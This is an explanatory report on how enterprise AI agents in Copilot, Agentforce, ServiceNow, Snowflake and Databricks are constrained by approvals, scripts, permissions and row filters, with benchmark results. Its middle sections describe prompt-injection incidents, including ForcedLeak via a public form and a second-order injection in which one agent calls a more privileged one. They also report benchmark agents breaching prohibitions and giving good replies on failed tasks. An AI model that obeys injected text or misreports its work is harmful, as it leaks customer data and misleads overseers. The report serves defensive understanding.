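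Microsoft's main defence was that the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. It also said its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact", but conceded that Copilot should have excluded the protected content.

Critics replied that permission was irrelevant. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* (2026) argued that customers had applied the labels and configured the rules correctly, but that this had made no difference. It added that Microsoft had not said how many organisations were affected. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, called the fault a failure of policy enforcement. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros questioned the company's testing, since confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items and that folder seems easy to test.

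Microsoft's defence is correct about access, and the incident was less serious for that reason, since the author of a draft already knows what it says. But organisations use these rules to keep Copilot away from material that their staff are allowed to read. The policies were intact in that nobody had changed them, but they failed to do this. The fault also meant that confidential text could spread, because a user might paste a summary into a new e-mail without noticing where it came from.

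Two outside experts expected more faults of this kind. Alan Woodward, a cyber security professor at the University of Surrey, said bugs were inevitable in tools that develop so fast. Nader Henein of Gartner called the mistake unavoidable for the same reason. Henein said organisations would normally switch such a feature off until their governance had caught up, but that pressure from AI hype made this nearly impossible. Repeating the Project Bunny test regularly, with labelled messages in several folders, is a more modest precaution that would have caught the fault without any help from Microsoft.

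### The person who reads before acting

These limits do not ensure that an answer is correct, so an adjacent assistant relies on a person to read the output before using it. Microsoft's older documentation for Copilot warns that responses may not be entirely factual, tells users to review them before sending them to others, and contrasts drafts and summaries with full automation.

This can be a strong safeguard, because a mistake in a draft has no effect until someone uses the draft, but how well it works depends on what the reader knows. Nora will probably notice if Copilot gets Alder's name wrong or promises a payment twice the size of the invoice. She is less likely to notice that it used last year's payment terms, and she has little chance of noticing that the search missed a relevant e-mail, since nothing on her screen points to it. She could check the draft against its sources, but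 doing so for every sentence would be about as much work as writing the reply herself.

Readers sometimes miss errors that have serious consequences. Times of AI (2026) reports that West Midlands Police, a British force, admitted in early 2026 that flawed intelligence had come partly from Microsoft's AI tool. This case does not show how often such errors are missed, and Microsoft's instructions to review the output are not evidence that users do so.

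The number of errors that get through depends on the reader as well as the model. If n is the number of drafts, e the share with a serious error and c the share of those errors that the reader catches, then:

errors sent = n × e × (1 − c)

A company can't infer the value of human review from the quality of the model. For example, suppose an office sends 200 drafts a month, 4% of them contain a serious error, and the staff catch three quarters of the errors, so two bad messages go out. A better model then reduces the error rate to 1%, but the staff come to trust it and catch only a quarter of the errors, so an average of 1.5 bad messages go out each month. The error rate has fallen by three quarters, but the number of bad messages has fallen by only a quarter. These figures are invented, and people may well stay more careful than this.

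A manager can measure c directly by putting known errors into a sample of drafts, letting staff handle them as usual, intercepting the messages before they are sent, and counting how many errors remain. The sample should include outdated terms and missing facts as well as obvious slips. If staff catch nearly all the wrong names but few of the outdated terms, showing the date and source of each term beside the draft will probably help more than asking staff to read more carefully.

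### When an assistant starts to act

The safeguard changes when an assistant's edits take effect before anyone has read them. In Excel, Copilot can modify a workbook directly. An update in November 2026 added links from its response to the changed cells, tables and sheets so that users can review them. The links make checking easier, but users still review the edits after Copilot has made them. This is a small risk in a private workbook, where the user can undo a mistake, and a larger one in a shared budget that a colleague may open before the review.

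An assistant is still an assistant if the only change is that it runs on a schedule. Microsoft lets users schedule prompts in Copilot, which then runs them automatically and returns the results to the conversation (Microsoft, 2026). If the prompt produces a weekly summary of supplier complaints, someone still has to read the summary before acting on it. If the same task emailed its findings to the suppliers, they could go out before anyone had read them.

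According to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork overview* (2026), Cowork sends e-mails, schedules meetings, posts in Teams and manages files, and the user approves each action before it happens. Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* (2026) says only that Cowork asks for approval before certain actions, including payments, messages to other people and changes to accounts. For recurring tasks, Cowork may ask for the required approvals during set-up, so that the task can later run unattended.

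The rules for repeated actions are also looser than "each action" suggests. In the spring 2026 preview, Microsoft offered an "Approve All" button for approving several pending actions at once, and a "Don't ask again" option that skipped the prompt for similar actions in the same conversation. In June, Microsoft still listed "Don't ask again" while promising that Cowork would not carry out sensitive actions without explicit consent. That promise can hold only if consent to one action, such as sending an e-mail, also counts as consent to the similar ones that follow. The August instructions mention neither option, so an organisation should check what its version offers.

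Tasks triggered by an event, such as an incoming e-mail, have a stricter rule. According to Microsoft's *What is New in Copilot Cowork*, Cowork prepares any outgoing message or update to another system, then holds it until the user approves.

| Function | Who takes the final step | When a person can check the content |
|---|---|---|
| Draft reply in Outlook | The user | Before the message leaves |
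| Changes to an Excel workbook | Copilot | After the change |
| Scheduled summary | The user, if anything follows from it | Before anyone acts on it |
| Cowork e-mail with individual approval | Cowork, after the user presses Send | Before the message leaves |
| Recurring Cowork task approved at set-up | Cowork | Possibly only after the action |

The first and last rows need quite different oversight, although both are part of Copilot. The user may barely notice moving from one to the other. Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026) describes a feature that detects when a request in the chat window needs more than an answer and offers to move it to Cowork. A company that approved Copilot as a drafting tool should therefore decide separately whether to allow Cowork and which actions it may take.

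Some restrictions don't depend on the user's attention. For example, Microsoft says Cowork can't delete files or folders in OneDrive or SharePoint, so a careless approval can't cause that loss. An approval at set-up gives much less protection. If Nora approves a weekly e-mail to suppliers in March, she can check the recipients and the instructions, but not the text that Cowork will write in June. Microsoft still holds users responsible for the actions Copilot takes on their behalf.

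## Agents inside a workflow

The result of an agent inside a workflow, unlike an assistant's draft, goes straight to the next step of a business process, often before anyone has read it. The process therefore has to do much of the checking, by limiting the actions the agent can choose and by running ordinary code around it.

Salesforce's Agentforce and ServiceNow's AI Agent Studio are two of the platforms on which companies build such agents.

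### One complaint from start to finish

Suppose Omar bought a coffee grinder from an online shop for 80 euros. It hasn't arrived, so he asks for a refund in the shop's chat window. The shop uses an Agentforce agent, which runs under its own account because Omar doesn't have one. Kharrat and van Leuken, who direct product management for Agentforce, describe how such an agent handles a message. The table applies their description to Omar's case, with invented refund rules.

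| Step | Who decides | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Fixed | Omar's message starts the agent |
| Classification | Model | The complaint goes to "Order problems" and not to "Product advice" |
| Preparation | Fixed, if the shop has scripted it | Code looks up the order and the delivery date |
| Choice of action | Model, from a list | The model picks "Refund an order" |
| Execution | Fixed | The shop's refund procedure starts |
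| Business-rule check | Fixed | The procedure pays only if the parcel is late and the amount is below 200 euros |
| Hand-over | Either | Code sends larger refunds to an employee, and the model can pass on a customer it can't help |
| Closure | Either | A scripted step closes the case, or the model judges that Omar has what he wanted |

For classification, Salesforce groups related actions into "subagents", which it called "topics" until April 2026. The model compares Omar's message and the conversation so far with each subagent's name and short description, then picks one. It has no other information about the subagents at this point, so a vague description can send a complaint to the wrong one. The model chooses again with every new message, so Omar can move on to a question about coffee filters. A hidden subagent without any actions receives messages that don't fit any other subagent.

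The model then receives the subagent's instructions, the available actions and the conversation. It can run an action, send Omar a question or answer him. After each action, it uses the result to choose what to do next. Before the final answer goes out, Agentforce checks that the answer is based on information from the actions or instructions and stays within the subagent's scope.

An action can start a flow, which is a sequence of steps that an administrator assembles on screen. An action can also run code, call an API, query a predictive model or send a prompt to a language model. Flows can contain prompts too, so the label "fixed" in the table is accurate only if the shop's refund procedure has none.

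An agent's whole job can be to hand work over to a person. The simplest agent in Salesforce's *Enterprise Agentic Architecture and Design Patterns* is a "greeter" that finds out what a customer wants, summarises it and passes the customer to the right employee. ServiceNow's *In-product experience for agentic workflows* describes a workflow that continues after a person approves the next step or answers the agent's question. A field called "Supervised by" names that person.

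### How the process limits the agent

An agent can take only the actions that someone has given it. If the shop's agent has no action for changing prices, Omar can't get it to discount the grinder. A short list of actions also helps the model choose the right one. Kharrat and van Leuken advise putting "Troubleshoot tech problems" and "Answer questions with knowledge" into separate subagents, because their descriptions are so similar that the model could confuse them. ServiceNow, which calls actions "tools", by default allows an agent 20 of them and lets it use the same one at most seven times in a row.

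The process can also fix the order of actions. In one of Salesforce's examples, a troubleshooting agent has an action that retrieves the repair steps for a device and another that suggests the next step to the customer. An instruction to retrieve the steps first would usually work, but the model might occasionally ignore it. The builder therefore stores the steps in a variable and puts a filter on the second action, which stays unavailable until the variable has a value. Once the problem is solved, a third action empties the variable. The shop could use the same method to withhold refunds until a customer has proved who they are. At any moment, the model can choose only from

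available actions = actions of the current subagent whose filters are satisfied

Required fields need more attention, because a form can enforce them for people but not for agents. ServiceNow can apply a form's required fields to records that an agent updates, but an administrator has to turn this on both for the whole system and for agents specifically. Otherwise, an agent may be able to close a case without giving a reason, even if the form requires one from employees.

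Spending limits belong in the refund procedure or in the application behind it. A limit written only in the agent's instructions is much weaker, as the test in Odoo showed. The procedure should also take the amount from the order record, because if the model supplies it, the model can refund 180 euros for an 80-euro grinder and stay under the limit.

Some safeguards limit how much work an agent can do. ServiceNow aborts further runs once an agent has updated the same record for the same purpose five times in 15 minutes, or created records for the same purpose 50 times. Another safeguard, the "kill switch", detects agents that keep running on many records (at least 25 by default). It only warns unless an administrator changes the setting.

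ServiceNow distinguishes a single agent from an agentic workflow, which its *Building AI Agents Guide* defines as several agents working as a team. According to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents*, a workflow fails if the user it runs for lacks access to any restricted component attached to it, even one the current case doesn't need. This strictness is safe, but it may tempt administrators to loosen the rules until the errors stop. Newly activated systems deny access to any agent that has no explicit access rule, while upgraded systems keep the older, more permissive default until an administrator opts in to the new one.

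### Code before and after the model

Filters determine which actions the model may choose, but the model still chooses among them. Agent Script, Salesforce's newer language for building agents, lets a company take some of those choices away from the model. Salesforce's *Get Started with Agent Script* describes it as a mix of plain-language instructions for conversation and program expressions for business rules.

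Salesforce's *Agent Script Flow of Control* works through an example of a late parcel, much like Omar's. Agentforce begins with an empty prompt and reads the script from top to bottom. It runs an action to get the delivery date, stores the date, and adds a sentence to the prompt telling the model to pass the date on. It then runs a second action to check whether the parcel is late. The parcel is late, so Agentforce adds an instruction to apologise. The model receives the prompt only after these steps, and then writes to the customer. The model never decides whether to look up the date or whether the parcel is late.

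A script can also force the agent into a different subagent. The switch is one-way and discards the instructions gathered so far. If the shop's script sends every unverified customer to an identity check, the model can't skip the check, even for someone who sounds convincing. Kharrat and van Leuken recommend such forced checks for money transfers, where they consider it unacceptable for a model to only "probably" ask for proof of identity.

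The guarantee applies to what the code does and much less to what the model writes. In another example from Kharrat and van Leuken, the script automatically approves loans for VIP customers and starts a credit check for everyone else. The model can't approve a loan for an ordinary customer, but it could still wrongly tell the customer that the loan was approved. Kharrat and van Leuken also say that a script can force the model to give a legal disclaimer word for word. But their example uses the same notation that elsewhere adds text to the prompt, and a model can reword text in its prompt. A company legally required to show the disclaimer should test whether the model repeats it exactly, or display it outside the agent's reply.

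Administrators who don't program can describe the rules in ordinary language, and Agentforce turns the description into a script. They should still have someone read the script, because "older than 30 days" could mean 30 days from the order or from delivery, and whichever meaning Agentforce writes into the script will apply to every customer.

### What the limits cannot stop

An agent can take a permitted action based on wrong facts. Suppose the courier's system lists Omar's grinder as lost when it is in a delivery van. Every check passes, the agent refunds him, and the grinder arrives that afternoon. An employee looking at the same screen would probably have made the same mistake. But the model can also make its own errors, such as picking the wrong one of Omar's two open orders.

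Permitted actions can also add up to a bad result. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) describes an agent that put a $15.50 purchase through twice. Its reply was fine, and it had taken the right kinds of action in the right order. Only a check of the customer's record revealed the error, because it showed 310 loyalty points instead of 155. A spending limit that applies to each payment separately can also miss an excessive total, since five refunds of 190 euros all pass a 200-euro limit. The procedure has to add up earlier refunds for the same order or customer before it pays another.

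Undoing a mistake doesn't always fix the problem. *BizAgentBench* (2026), a set of 50 long tasks based on the work of a payments company, treats an unauthorised payment as a compliance violation even if the money comes back. A process that checks only the final balance would miss the violation.

Hostile text is a particular problem for agents that read what customers write, since anyone can fill in a public form. In September 2025, the security company Noma Security disclosed ForcedLeak, a weakness in Salesforce's Agentforce that could have let outsiders steal customer data through a sales enquiry form. The missing control was an enforced list of trusted web addresses. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, Salesforce now enforces the list and has secured an expired domain that attackers could have exploited.

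This repair limits the damage from an attack but does not stop the agent from following hostile instructions. In an alert quoted by The Hacker News (2025), Salesforce describes it as protection against data leaving "after a successful prompt injection". The agent could still misuse the actions available to it inside the company's system. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) records that another company, Capsule Security, later found a further leak through public forms in Agentforce and one in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Salesforce and Microsoft have patched them.

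In August 2025, Salesforce began requiring confirmation before standard actions such as cancelling an order, resetting a password or updating a customer's contact details, according to its *Security Advisories*. Companies have to set this requirement themselves for actions they build. In a customer chat, the person who confirms is presumably often the customer, so confirmation helps against instructions planted by a third party but does little against a malicious customer.

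### Agents that could call one another

In ServiceNow, the risk came from default settings. According to the security company AppOmni, ServiceNow put agents into the same team by default and made each one discoverable to the others when an administrator published it (The Hacker News, 2025). Text written by someone other than an agent's user could therefore lead that agent to call on a more powerful one. AppOmni warned that criminals could use this to steal data or gain further access to internal systems.

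The system lacked a control separating agents that read outside text from agents with high privileges. An administrator may have given the agent that reads outside text only two harmless tools, but it can indirectly use the tools of every agent it can call. Reviewing the agents one at a time would not reveal this.

ServiceNow replied that the system worked as intended and did not change the defaults, but it made its documentation clearer about the risk. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* lists the recommended fixes: splitting agents into teams by duty, running privileged agents in supervised mode and keeping the autonomous override off. Supervised mode requires a person to oversee a tool before it acts, and the override removes that requirement for a whole workflow. The override is off by default, according to ServiceNow's documentation.

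ServiceNow is right that cooperation between agents is a feature, and a company needs it if it wants one agent to pass a laptop request to another. But AppOmni's Aaron Costello also has a point that the settings are easy to overlook. Separate teams would have been the safer default, because an administrator who needs two agents to cooperate will notice when they can't, while nobody is likely to notice a connection that no one asked for until someone misuses it.

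### What the benchmarks measure

*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) is one of the first detailed tests of agents in business software. The Salesforce team filled two Salesforce systems with invented data: 29,101 records for a company that sells to businesses and 54,569 for one that sells to consumers. They wrote 100 questions for each of 19 tasks in each company. In one version of the test, the agent got the whole request at once. In the other, a second language model played a user who released the details bit by bit.

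The best of the nine models was Gemini 2.5 Pro, with these success rates:

| Skill | Business sales, one message | Business sales, conversation | Consumer sales, one message | Consumer sales, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a workflow | 83.0% | 54.5% | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| Checking policy | 41.0% | 27.0% | 42.0% | 25.8% |
| Reasoning about text | 34.7% | 20.7% | 36.2% | 19.8% |
| Querying data | 57.6% | 38.3% | 64.9% | 35.9% |
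| Average | 54.1% | 35.1% | 58.3% | 30.0% |

Workflow tasks were the easiest, which supports using agents for defined steps. But the advantage shrank when the agent had to ask for missing details. In 9 of the 20 failed conversations that the researchers examined, the agent never collected everything it needed. A form with required fields would help by collecting details such as the order number before the model starts. The agents could only search and query the data, and a workflow task ended with an answer, such as the queue a case should go to. The high scores therefore measure whether the agent could identify the right action, not whether it could carry it out.

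Huang and colleagues also asked the agents for information they should have withheld, including other customers' details, internal sales figures and unpublished pricing rules. With the standard instructions, no model refused more than 3% of these requests. An explicit instruction to protect confidential data raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusals from 0.4% to 24.2% when the request came in a single message, but its success on ordinary customer questions fell from 38.8% to 33.1%. With the same instruction, GPT-4o mini refused 62.9% and did no worse on ordinary questions, though it answered only 8.5% of those correctly to begin with. Newer models may well refuse more often, but companies should rely on access rules instead, because an agent can't reveal another customer's address if it can't retrieve it.

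Later benchmarks focus more on what agents change. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes τ²-bench as covering airline, retail and telecom service, including requests that the agent must refuse. The benchmark checks the final state of the database as well as statements about what the agent should have done. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) divides a simulated company among 11 agents in six departments, each with its own permissions. The models struggled to delegate, pass on relevant context and finish workflows. When code moves a case through the process, the model no longer has to do some of these tasks.

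The newest results come from Banerjee and colleagues, also at Salesforce, who published *CRM-Agent-Bench* on 2 December 2026. It has 555 tasks in nine areas, including retail, payments and customer support. A simulated user talks to an agent that can change records, and the agent gets only the tools for its current part of the process, much as in Agentforce. Each task has its own set of checks, which may cover the actions, their order, the reply and the final records. Every check c scores 1 or 0, and the task counts as a success only if they all pass:

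success = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

The sixteen systems succeeded on between 64.3% and 83.6% of tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did best. Customer support was by far the hardest area, with an average success rate of 56.4% and a top score of 68.0%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2025 because the tasks and scoring differ. Newer models may do better, since the sixteen didn't include GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5, which the researchers used only to play customers in an additional test.

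A good reply was not a reliable sign that the work was done. Of the 555 tasks, 402 had a check on the reply, for a total of 6,432 attempts across the sixteen systems. In 650 of these attempts, about one in ten, the reply passed but the task failed. A manager who reads only the chats would count these as successes. Results also varied between runs: Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 85.5% over three rounds but solved only 78.2% of the tasks in all three, so one successful trial of a workflow is fairly weak evidence that the next will succeed.

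In the 165 tasks with an explicit prohibition, the agents respected it in 91.2% of attempts but completed the whole task in only 66.8%. The 8.8% breach rate somewhat overstates the harm because it includes forbidden actions that the software blocked. Of the 876 failed attempts, 232 involved a breach. In the other 644, the agent obeyed the prohibitions but made a different mistake.

### Predictable steps and unusual cases

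More prohibitions could have prevented at most about a quarter of those failures. The most common error overall was a mismatch between the actions the agent took and those the task required, and compulsory steps may help more with that. For example, if a single flow issues the refund, updates the order and notifies the warehouse, the model can't skip the notification. The benchmark didn't compare scripted and unscripted versions of the same agent, so it doesn't show how much scripting would help.

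A scripted process is also easier to review. An administrator can read each branch, test it with a few invented customers and know that any customer with the same data will take the same path. When an agent can choose freely among ten actions, the administrator can only test many conversations and estimate how often the agent goes wrong.

The drawback of a workflow is that someone has to foresee the cases. Oracle, which also sells workflow agents, argues that the most important work doesn't fit predefined paths. It has a commercial reason to say so, but the argument describes customer service fairly well. Omar's parcel may have gone to a neighbour who has since moved, or he may prefer getting the grinder by Friday to getting his money back. A script that offers only "refund" and "wait" helps in neither case.

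Kharrat and van Leuken also warn against scripting an agent too heavily, which turns it into a "glorified chatbot". A single script for 500 kinds of IT request would be very hard to maintain, because any policy change could break something else. They prefer to let the model recognise the request and then start a separate, fixed procedure for it. Like ELCA, they advise against using a language model where every step is already known.

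Their general advice is to start with a loosely constrained agent, watch the logs and script the parts where it fails. This is reasonable for an agent that answers questions about opening hours, but not for one that issues refunds, because the failures in the logs could include money already sent to the wrong people. For payments and identity checks, they too recommend scripted control. A shop could script the identity check, the refund limit and the closing steps before launch, and let the model work out what went wrong with the parcel and which remedy to suggest.

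Unusual cases then go to employees, which takes their time but does little harm if the hand-over works. Their decisions also show where the process is too restrictive. If staff resolve 40 of these cases a month by sending a replacement, the shop should probably give the agent a replacement action with its own limit. ServiceNow keeps versions of a workflow's list of steps and lets administrators filter the activity log by version, so a company can compare how many cases reach its staff before and after such a change.

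## Agents in the data layer

The application enforces the limits on a refund agent. A data-layer agent bypasses the application, so its limits have to come mostly from the database's own permissions.

Most agents in the data layer read from a data warehouse, a database where a company copies records from sales, finance and other systems so that analysts can study them together. Snowflake and Databricks run two of the most widely used warehouse platforms, and both offer agents that answer questions in ordinary language.

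### From a question to an answer

Suppose a sales director asks an agent which regions lost the most customers in spring. The agent has to turn the question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases.

A data agent first looks for the right tables, which is hard in a warehouse full of old copies. To test such agents, *SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) simulates several companies, including a coffee chain with about 1,400 tables. A keyword search returned every necessary table in its first 50 results for only 55% of the questions about the chain. Databricks shortens the search by having an analyst pick the tables in advance. Each agent can use up to 50 tables or views, according to Databricks' *Create and manage a Genie Agent*, and doesn't query any others, even if its instructions mention them.

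The agent also needs the company's definitions. A "lost" customer could be one who ended a contract or one who hasn't ordered for 90 days, and which region lost the most customers may depend on the definition. A semantic layer can record these definitions. According to *Semantic View Editor*, Snowflake's version can hold business names for the physical tables, the relationships between those tables, metrics, synonyms, and verified queries that serve as examples. Databricks uses example queries and written instructions for much the same purpose.

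A definition can contain details that no model could guess from the column names. One of Zhang and colleagues' simulated companies is a bank that ranks its districts by "net deposit inflow":

net deposit inflow = credits − debits, without loan flows and interest

Ordinary transfers at this bank have an empty code field. In SQL, the filter "code is not loan" also drops rows where the code is empty, so the query has to keep those rows explicitly. Otherwise it runs without an error and returns a wrong ranking.

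Once the agent has the tables and definitions, it writes the query. For Priya, it might count the contracts that ended between March and May, excluding those of customers who signed a new one straight away, and group the results by region.

Databricks then runs the query using two sets of credentials. The author who set up the agent provides the credentials for computing power, so Priya needs no rights to the machines. Access to the data depends on her own permissions, and the query history lists the query under her name. In the earlier formula, her permissions are U and the attached tables are part of A.

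Users may see different data from the same tables depending on how they access them. Microsoft's *Explain how Unity Catalog governs Genie answers across surfaces* describes agents built in Copilot Studio on top of Databricks data. The builder can have the agent use each user's credentials or the builder's own for everyone. With the builder's credentials, users may see data they aren't authorized to see. Microsoft also documents dashboards where the agent uses the publisher's credentials. Administrators therefore have to check every route to the data.

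According to Snowflake's *Best practices for developing and deploying semantic views*, a person can query a semantic view without access to the tables beneath it, but an agent must run under a role that can read both. Anyone with that role can also query the tables directly and ignore the view's definitions, so the semantic view helps with accuracy but doesn't limit what they can query.

Snowflake recommends a separate role for each subject, such as sales analysis. Its template gives the role access to all future tables in the same part of the database. This saves work, but if someone later adds a table of sales bonuses there, every holder of the role can read it immediately.

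While the query runs, the platform removes any rows and hides any values that Priya isn't allowed to see. The agent receives what is left and puts it into words. If she has no access to the data at all, Databricks returns an empty response, which she could easily take to mean that no region lost any customers.

### Row filters and masks

Row-level security controls which records in a table a person can see, and masking controls which values they see in a column. For example, row-level security could limit Ben, who manages the northern region, to northern customers. Masking could show customers' phone numbers to the service team and asterisks to everyone else.

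The database applies access rules itself. Snowflake's *Understanding row access policies* explains that when a query reaches a protected table, Snowflake creates a temporary secure view of the table, tests each row against the policy, and returns only the rows that pass. The agent can't get around the filter by phrasing the query differently. Rules on a table also apply when someone queries it through a semantic view.

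Filters can make a correct query misleading. If a filter limits results to the northern region, a user who asks how many customers the company lost gets only the northern figure. The SQL is right and the figure is plausible, but it isn't the company-wide total the user asked for. An agent should state which records its answer covers, at least when a filter applies.

A small mistake in a filter can also disable it. In an example from Databricks' *Row filters and column masks*, a filter on a table of four employees' salaries should show only the employee who has no department, but it declares the department as a number when it is text. With strict type checking off, Databricks silently turns each department name into an empty value, so the filter shows all four salaries. With strict type checking on, the same mistake causes an error. An administrator should test each filter by signing in as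 someone who ought to see nothing.

Masking a column does not mask the sample values that a Snowflake semantic view can include to help the agent recognise what the column contains. Snowflake stores these values as part of the view's description, so a user who looks up the description can read them. Snowflake suggests using invented values for sensitive columns.

### Rules that stay behind in the application

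Many companies have never written access rules for their data warehouse because their applications controlled access. A CRM system, for example, may show each regional manager only the customers in that region, but this rule is in the application's code. The nightly copy to the warehouse includes every region's customers but not that code, so an agent that reads the copy can give any manager the whole list. An agent could also do this by reading the CRM system's own database through the application's shared account.

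Snowflake warns that companies need extra steps if they have shared their data through service accounts or reporting tools. Giving everyone broad access to the tables is quick, but it is safer to recreate the CRM system's access rule as a row filter, which requires someone to maintain a list of who manages which region. If a manager moves from the north to another region on Monday morning, the CRM system may update their access immediately, while the warehouse still shows them the north's data until its next update.

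Each new copy of the data may lack the original's filter. Databricks prevents users from cloning a filtered table, opening its underlying files directly or building an AI search index from it. But users exempted by a central policy can still clone the table, and filters don't apply to data once it has been exported to a spreadsheet.

In *The Agentic Company OS*, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) propose a much more thorough kind of copy. They would compile a company's knowledge into linked pages of text, perhaps one per customer, because they expect agents to reason better over connected prose than over separate fields. They haven't shown that this works better, and they leave open how to control who can read what. Controlling access would be hard because a row filter can hide a late payment in a table but not a sentence about it on a customer's page.

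### Permitted answers that reveal a forbidden one

Filters and masks give little protection against someone who combines several answers. Suppose a company hides individual salaries but lets managers ask for averages. The five members of a team earn 62,000 euros on average. One of them leaves, and the other four average 60,000. If nobody else's pay has changed, the leaver earned

5 × 62,000 − 4 × 60,000 = 310,000 − 240,000 = 70,000

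Together, the two answers reveal an individual salary, although neither contains one. Even if nobody has left, a manager can ask for the team's average pay with and without the people hired in May. If only one person was hired then, the same subtraction reveals that person's salary. Statistical offices have dealt with this problem for decades. An agent makes it more pressing because it can ask many questions in a few seconds and do the arithmetic itself, perhaps for a user who only wanted to know why the average had changed.

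The usual defence is a minimum group size. If the database doesn't return averages for groups of fewer than five people, it blocks the second answer above. But if a department shrinks from 50 people to 49, both groups are large enough, and the same subtraction reveals the leaver's pay.

Rounding helps most where the minimum group size fails to protect a salary. If the database rounds averages to the nearest 1,000 euros, each can be off by up to 500. For the small team, the two totals are off by at most 2,500 and 2,000 euros, so the calculated salary is within 4,500 euros of the real one. For the department, the possible error is 25,000 + 24,500 = 49,500 euros, which makes the result almost useless. The two defences work well together, although someone who compares many overlapping groups may be able to narrow the range.

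A database can also add a small random amount to each answer. Differential privacy is a mathematical version of this that limits how much any one person's record can affect the results. If the random amount is new each time, someone can ask the same question 100 times and average the answers, which cuts the typical error to a tenth. The database therefore has to limit the total number of questions, and it will eventually refuse a legitimate one. Another option is to check each user's earlier queries for suspicious overlaps, but this misses two colleagues who compare their answers.

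Databricks warns that an error message such as "division by zero" could reveal a value that a filter or mask should hide, and its query engine runs somewhat slower to prevent this. For most companies, the simplest protection is to leave the salary table off the agent's list of tables unless people need to ask about pay.

### How often the answers are right

A query that the database can't run produces an error, but a query that uses the wrong table or definition can return a number that looks perfectly normal. Zhang and colleagues measured how often this kind of agent gets the right result on 256 questions about their simulated companies. They varied the information available to the model:

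| Information available | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table structure only | 33.3% | 41.9% | 54.6% |
| Table structure and one document | 42.3% | 56.2% | 71.2% |
| Search tools, several steps | 54.6% | 76.6% | 86.6% |
| Files and a command line, several steps | 47.1% | 77.7% | 88.8% |

Access to the definitions mattered about as much as the choice of model. DeepSeek with search tools did much better than Opus with only the table structure. For a simulated music shop, whose rules were mostly in memos, access to the definitions raised Opus's score from 15.5% to 94.0%.

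Companies may get worse results from their own documents, because 93% of the test documents contained ready-made pieces of SQL, which a typical policy memo does not. On the other hand, some answers failed only because of their format. The test also included one realistic kind of untidiness, with an outdated version of a necessary fact still in circulation for 64% of the questions.

Agents score much lower on harder tasks. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati et al., 2026) simulates a New York food delivery company with 81 million orders spread over 235 tables. Agents had to forecast costs, ban fraudulent accounts and divide up budgets, and the simulation calculated the consequences. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 14 models tested, solved only 34.8% of the 210 tasks. The data warehouse had no outdated or contradictory tables, so in that respect it was easier to work with than a real one.

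Many of the failures were careful analyses that started from a wrong assumption. One task was to determine whether discounts had paid off among members and non-members. Members whose cards were declined lost their benefits after seven days, but their contracts stayed in the records for weeks. Twenty-four of the failed attempts relied on the contract dates, and seven of those got every other figure right to within a few dollars. A manager would almost certainly have missed the mistake in the finished table. The three successful attempts used the billing history and compared the result with orders on which a member had received a benefit.

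Another task was to cut $9.6 million from courier bonuses. GPT-6 Astra cut them where they bought the fewest working hours. But the company paid these bonuses to avoid more expensive surge pay, so the plan would have lost $86,281, while an equal cut everywhere would have saved about $400,000. Opus worked out what the bonuses were for, and its plan would have saved $3.09 million of a possible $3.12 million. A sentence or two of business context can improve results more than a better model can. When the instructions stated the purpose and mentioned that the data included a comparison group, the average score across all models and settings rose from 18.5 to 61.7 out of 100.

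Agents look better on older benchmarks. The best score on Spider 2.0-Snow, a well-known test of writing SQL, has risen from 23.8% when the test was released to 96.7%. But *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) examined the answer keys, and Tomitsuka and colleagues report that 62.8% of the test's published reference queries were faulty. Unless someone has since corrected the key, an agent that answers correctly should lose points on some of those questions, so a near-perfect score is hard to interpret.

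Some questions can't be answered as asked because the data is missing or the wording is ambiguous. Lee (2026), in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, built a small agent that follows fixed rules about when to answer and checks every result before returning it. On 80 invented tasks, 35.1% of its answers were false successes, compared with 75.4% for a larger model without these checks. It returned no wrong numbers for questions it could answer, and all 13 of its remaining errors were answers to questions where it should have asked for clarification or declined. The models and the test were small, so the exact gain is uncertain, but a company's own trial should include a few unanswerable questions.

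Such a trial need not be expensive. Analysts can collect 50 questions they have already answered by hand, ask the agent each one several times and compare the results. In daily use, an agent can show the definition, tables and dates behind each figure, so that someone like Priya can at least see whether "lost" meant what she had in mind.

### Writing to the database

An agent's mistaken write to a database changes the company's records immediately, unlike a wrong answer. Databases have separate permissions for reading a table and for adding, changing or deleting its rows. An agent that only answers questions should use an account with only read permission, so that neither a bad query nor a hidden instruction in a customer's message can alter a record through that account.

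Suppose instead that Nora's purchasing agent can write directly to the database, and that Alder emails a new bank account number. The table compares a typical direct write with one made through the purchasing application's API.

| Control | Through the API | Directly in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | The application checks that the account number is valid | The database checks only that the entry has the right type and length |
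| Segregation of duties | The change waits for a second employee | The change takes effect at once |
| Notifications | The application writes to the supplier's existing contact | Nobody hears of the change |
| History | The application records the old number, the new one and who made the change | The application's history has no entry, and an investigator has to turn to the database's logs |

If a fraudster sent the e-mail, the second employee or the notification might stop the next payment. With a direct write, the company may not discover the fraud until the real Alder complains that it hasn't been paid.

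Direct writes can also leave records inconsistent, because one business event often affects many tables. In Tomitsuka and colleagues' simulated company, a single order leads to dispatch decisions, courier pay, a restaurant payout and balanced accounting entries. An agent that cancels an order by deleting one row could leave the courier's pay and the accounts unchanged. A well-built API prevents this with a cancel function that updates all the affected records together.

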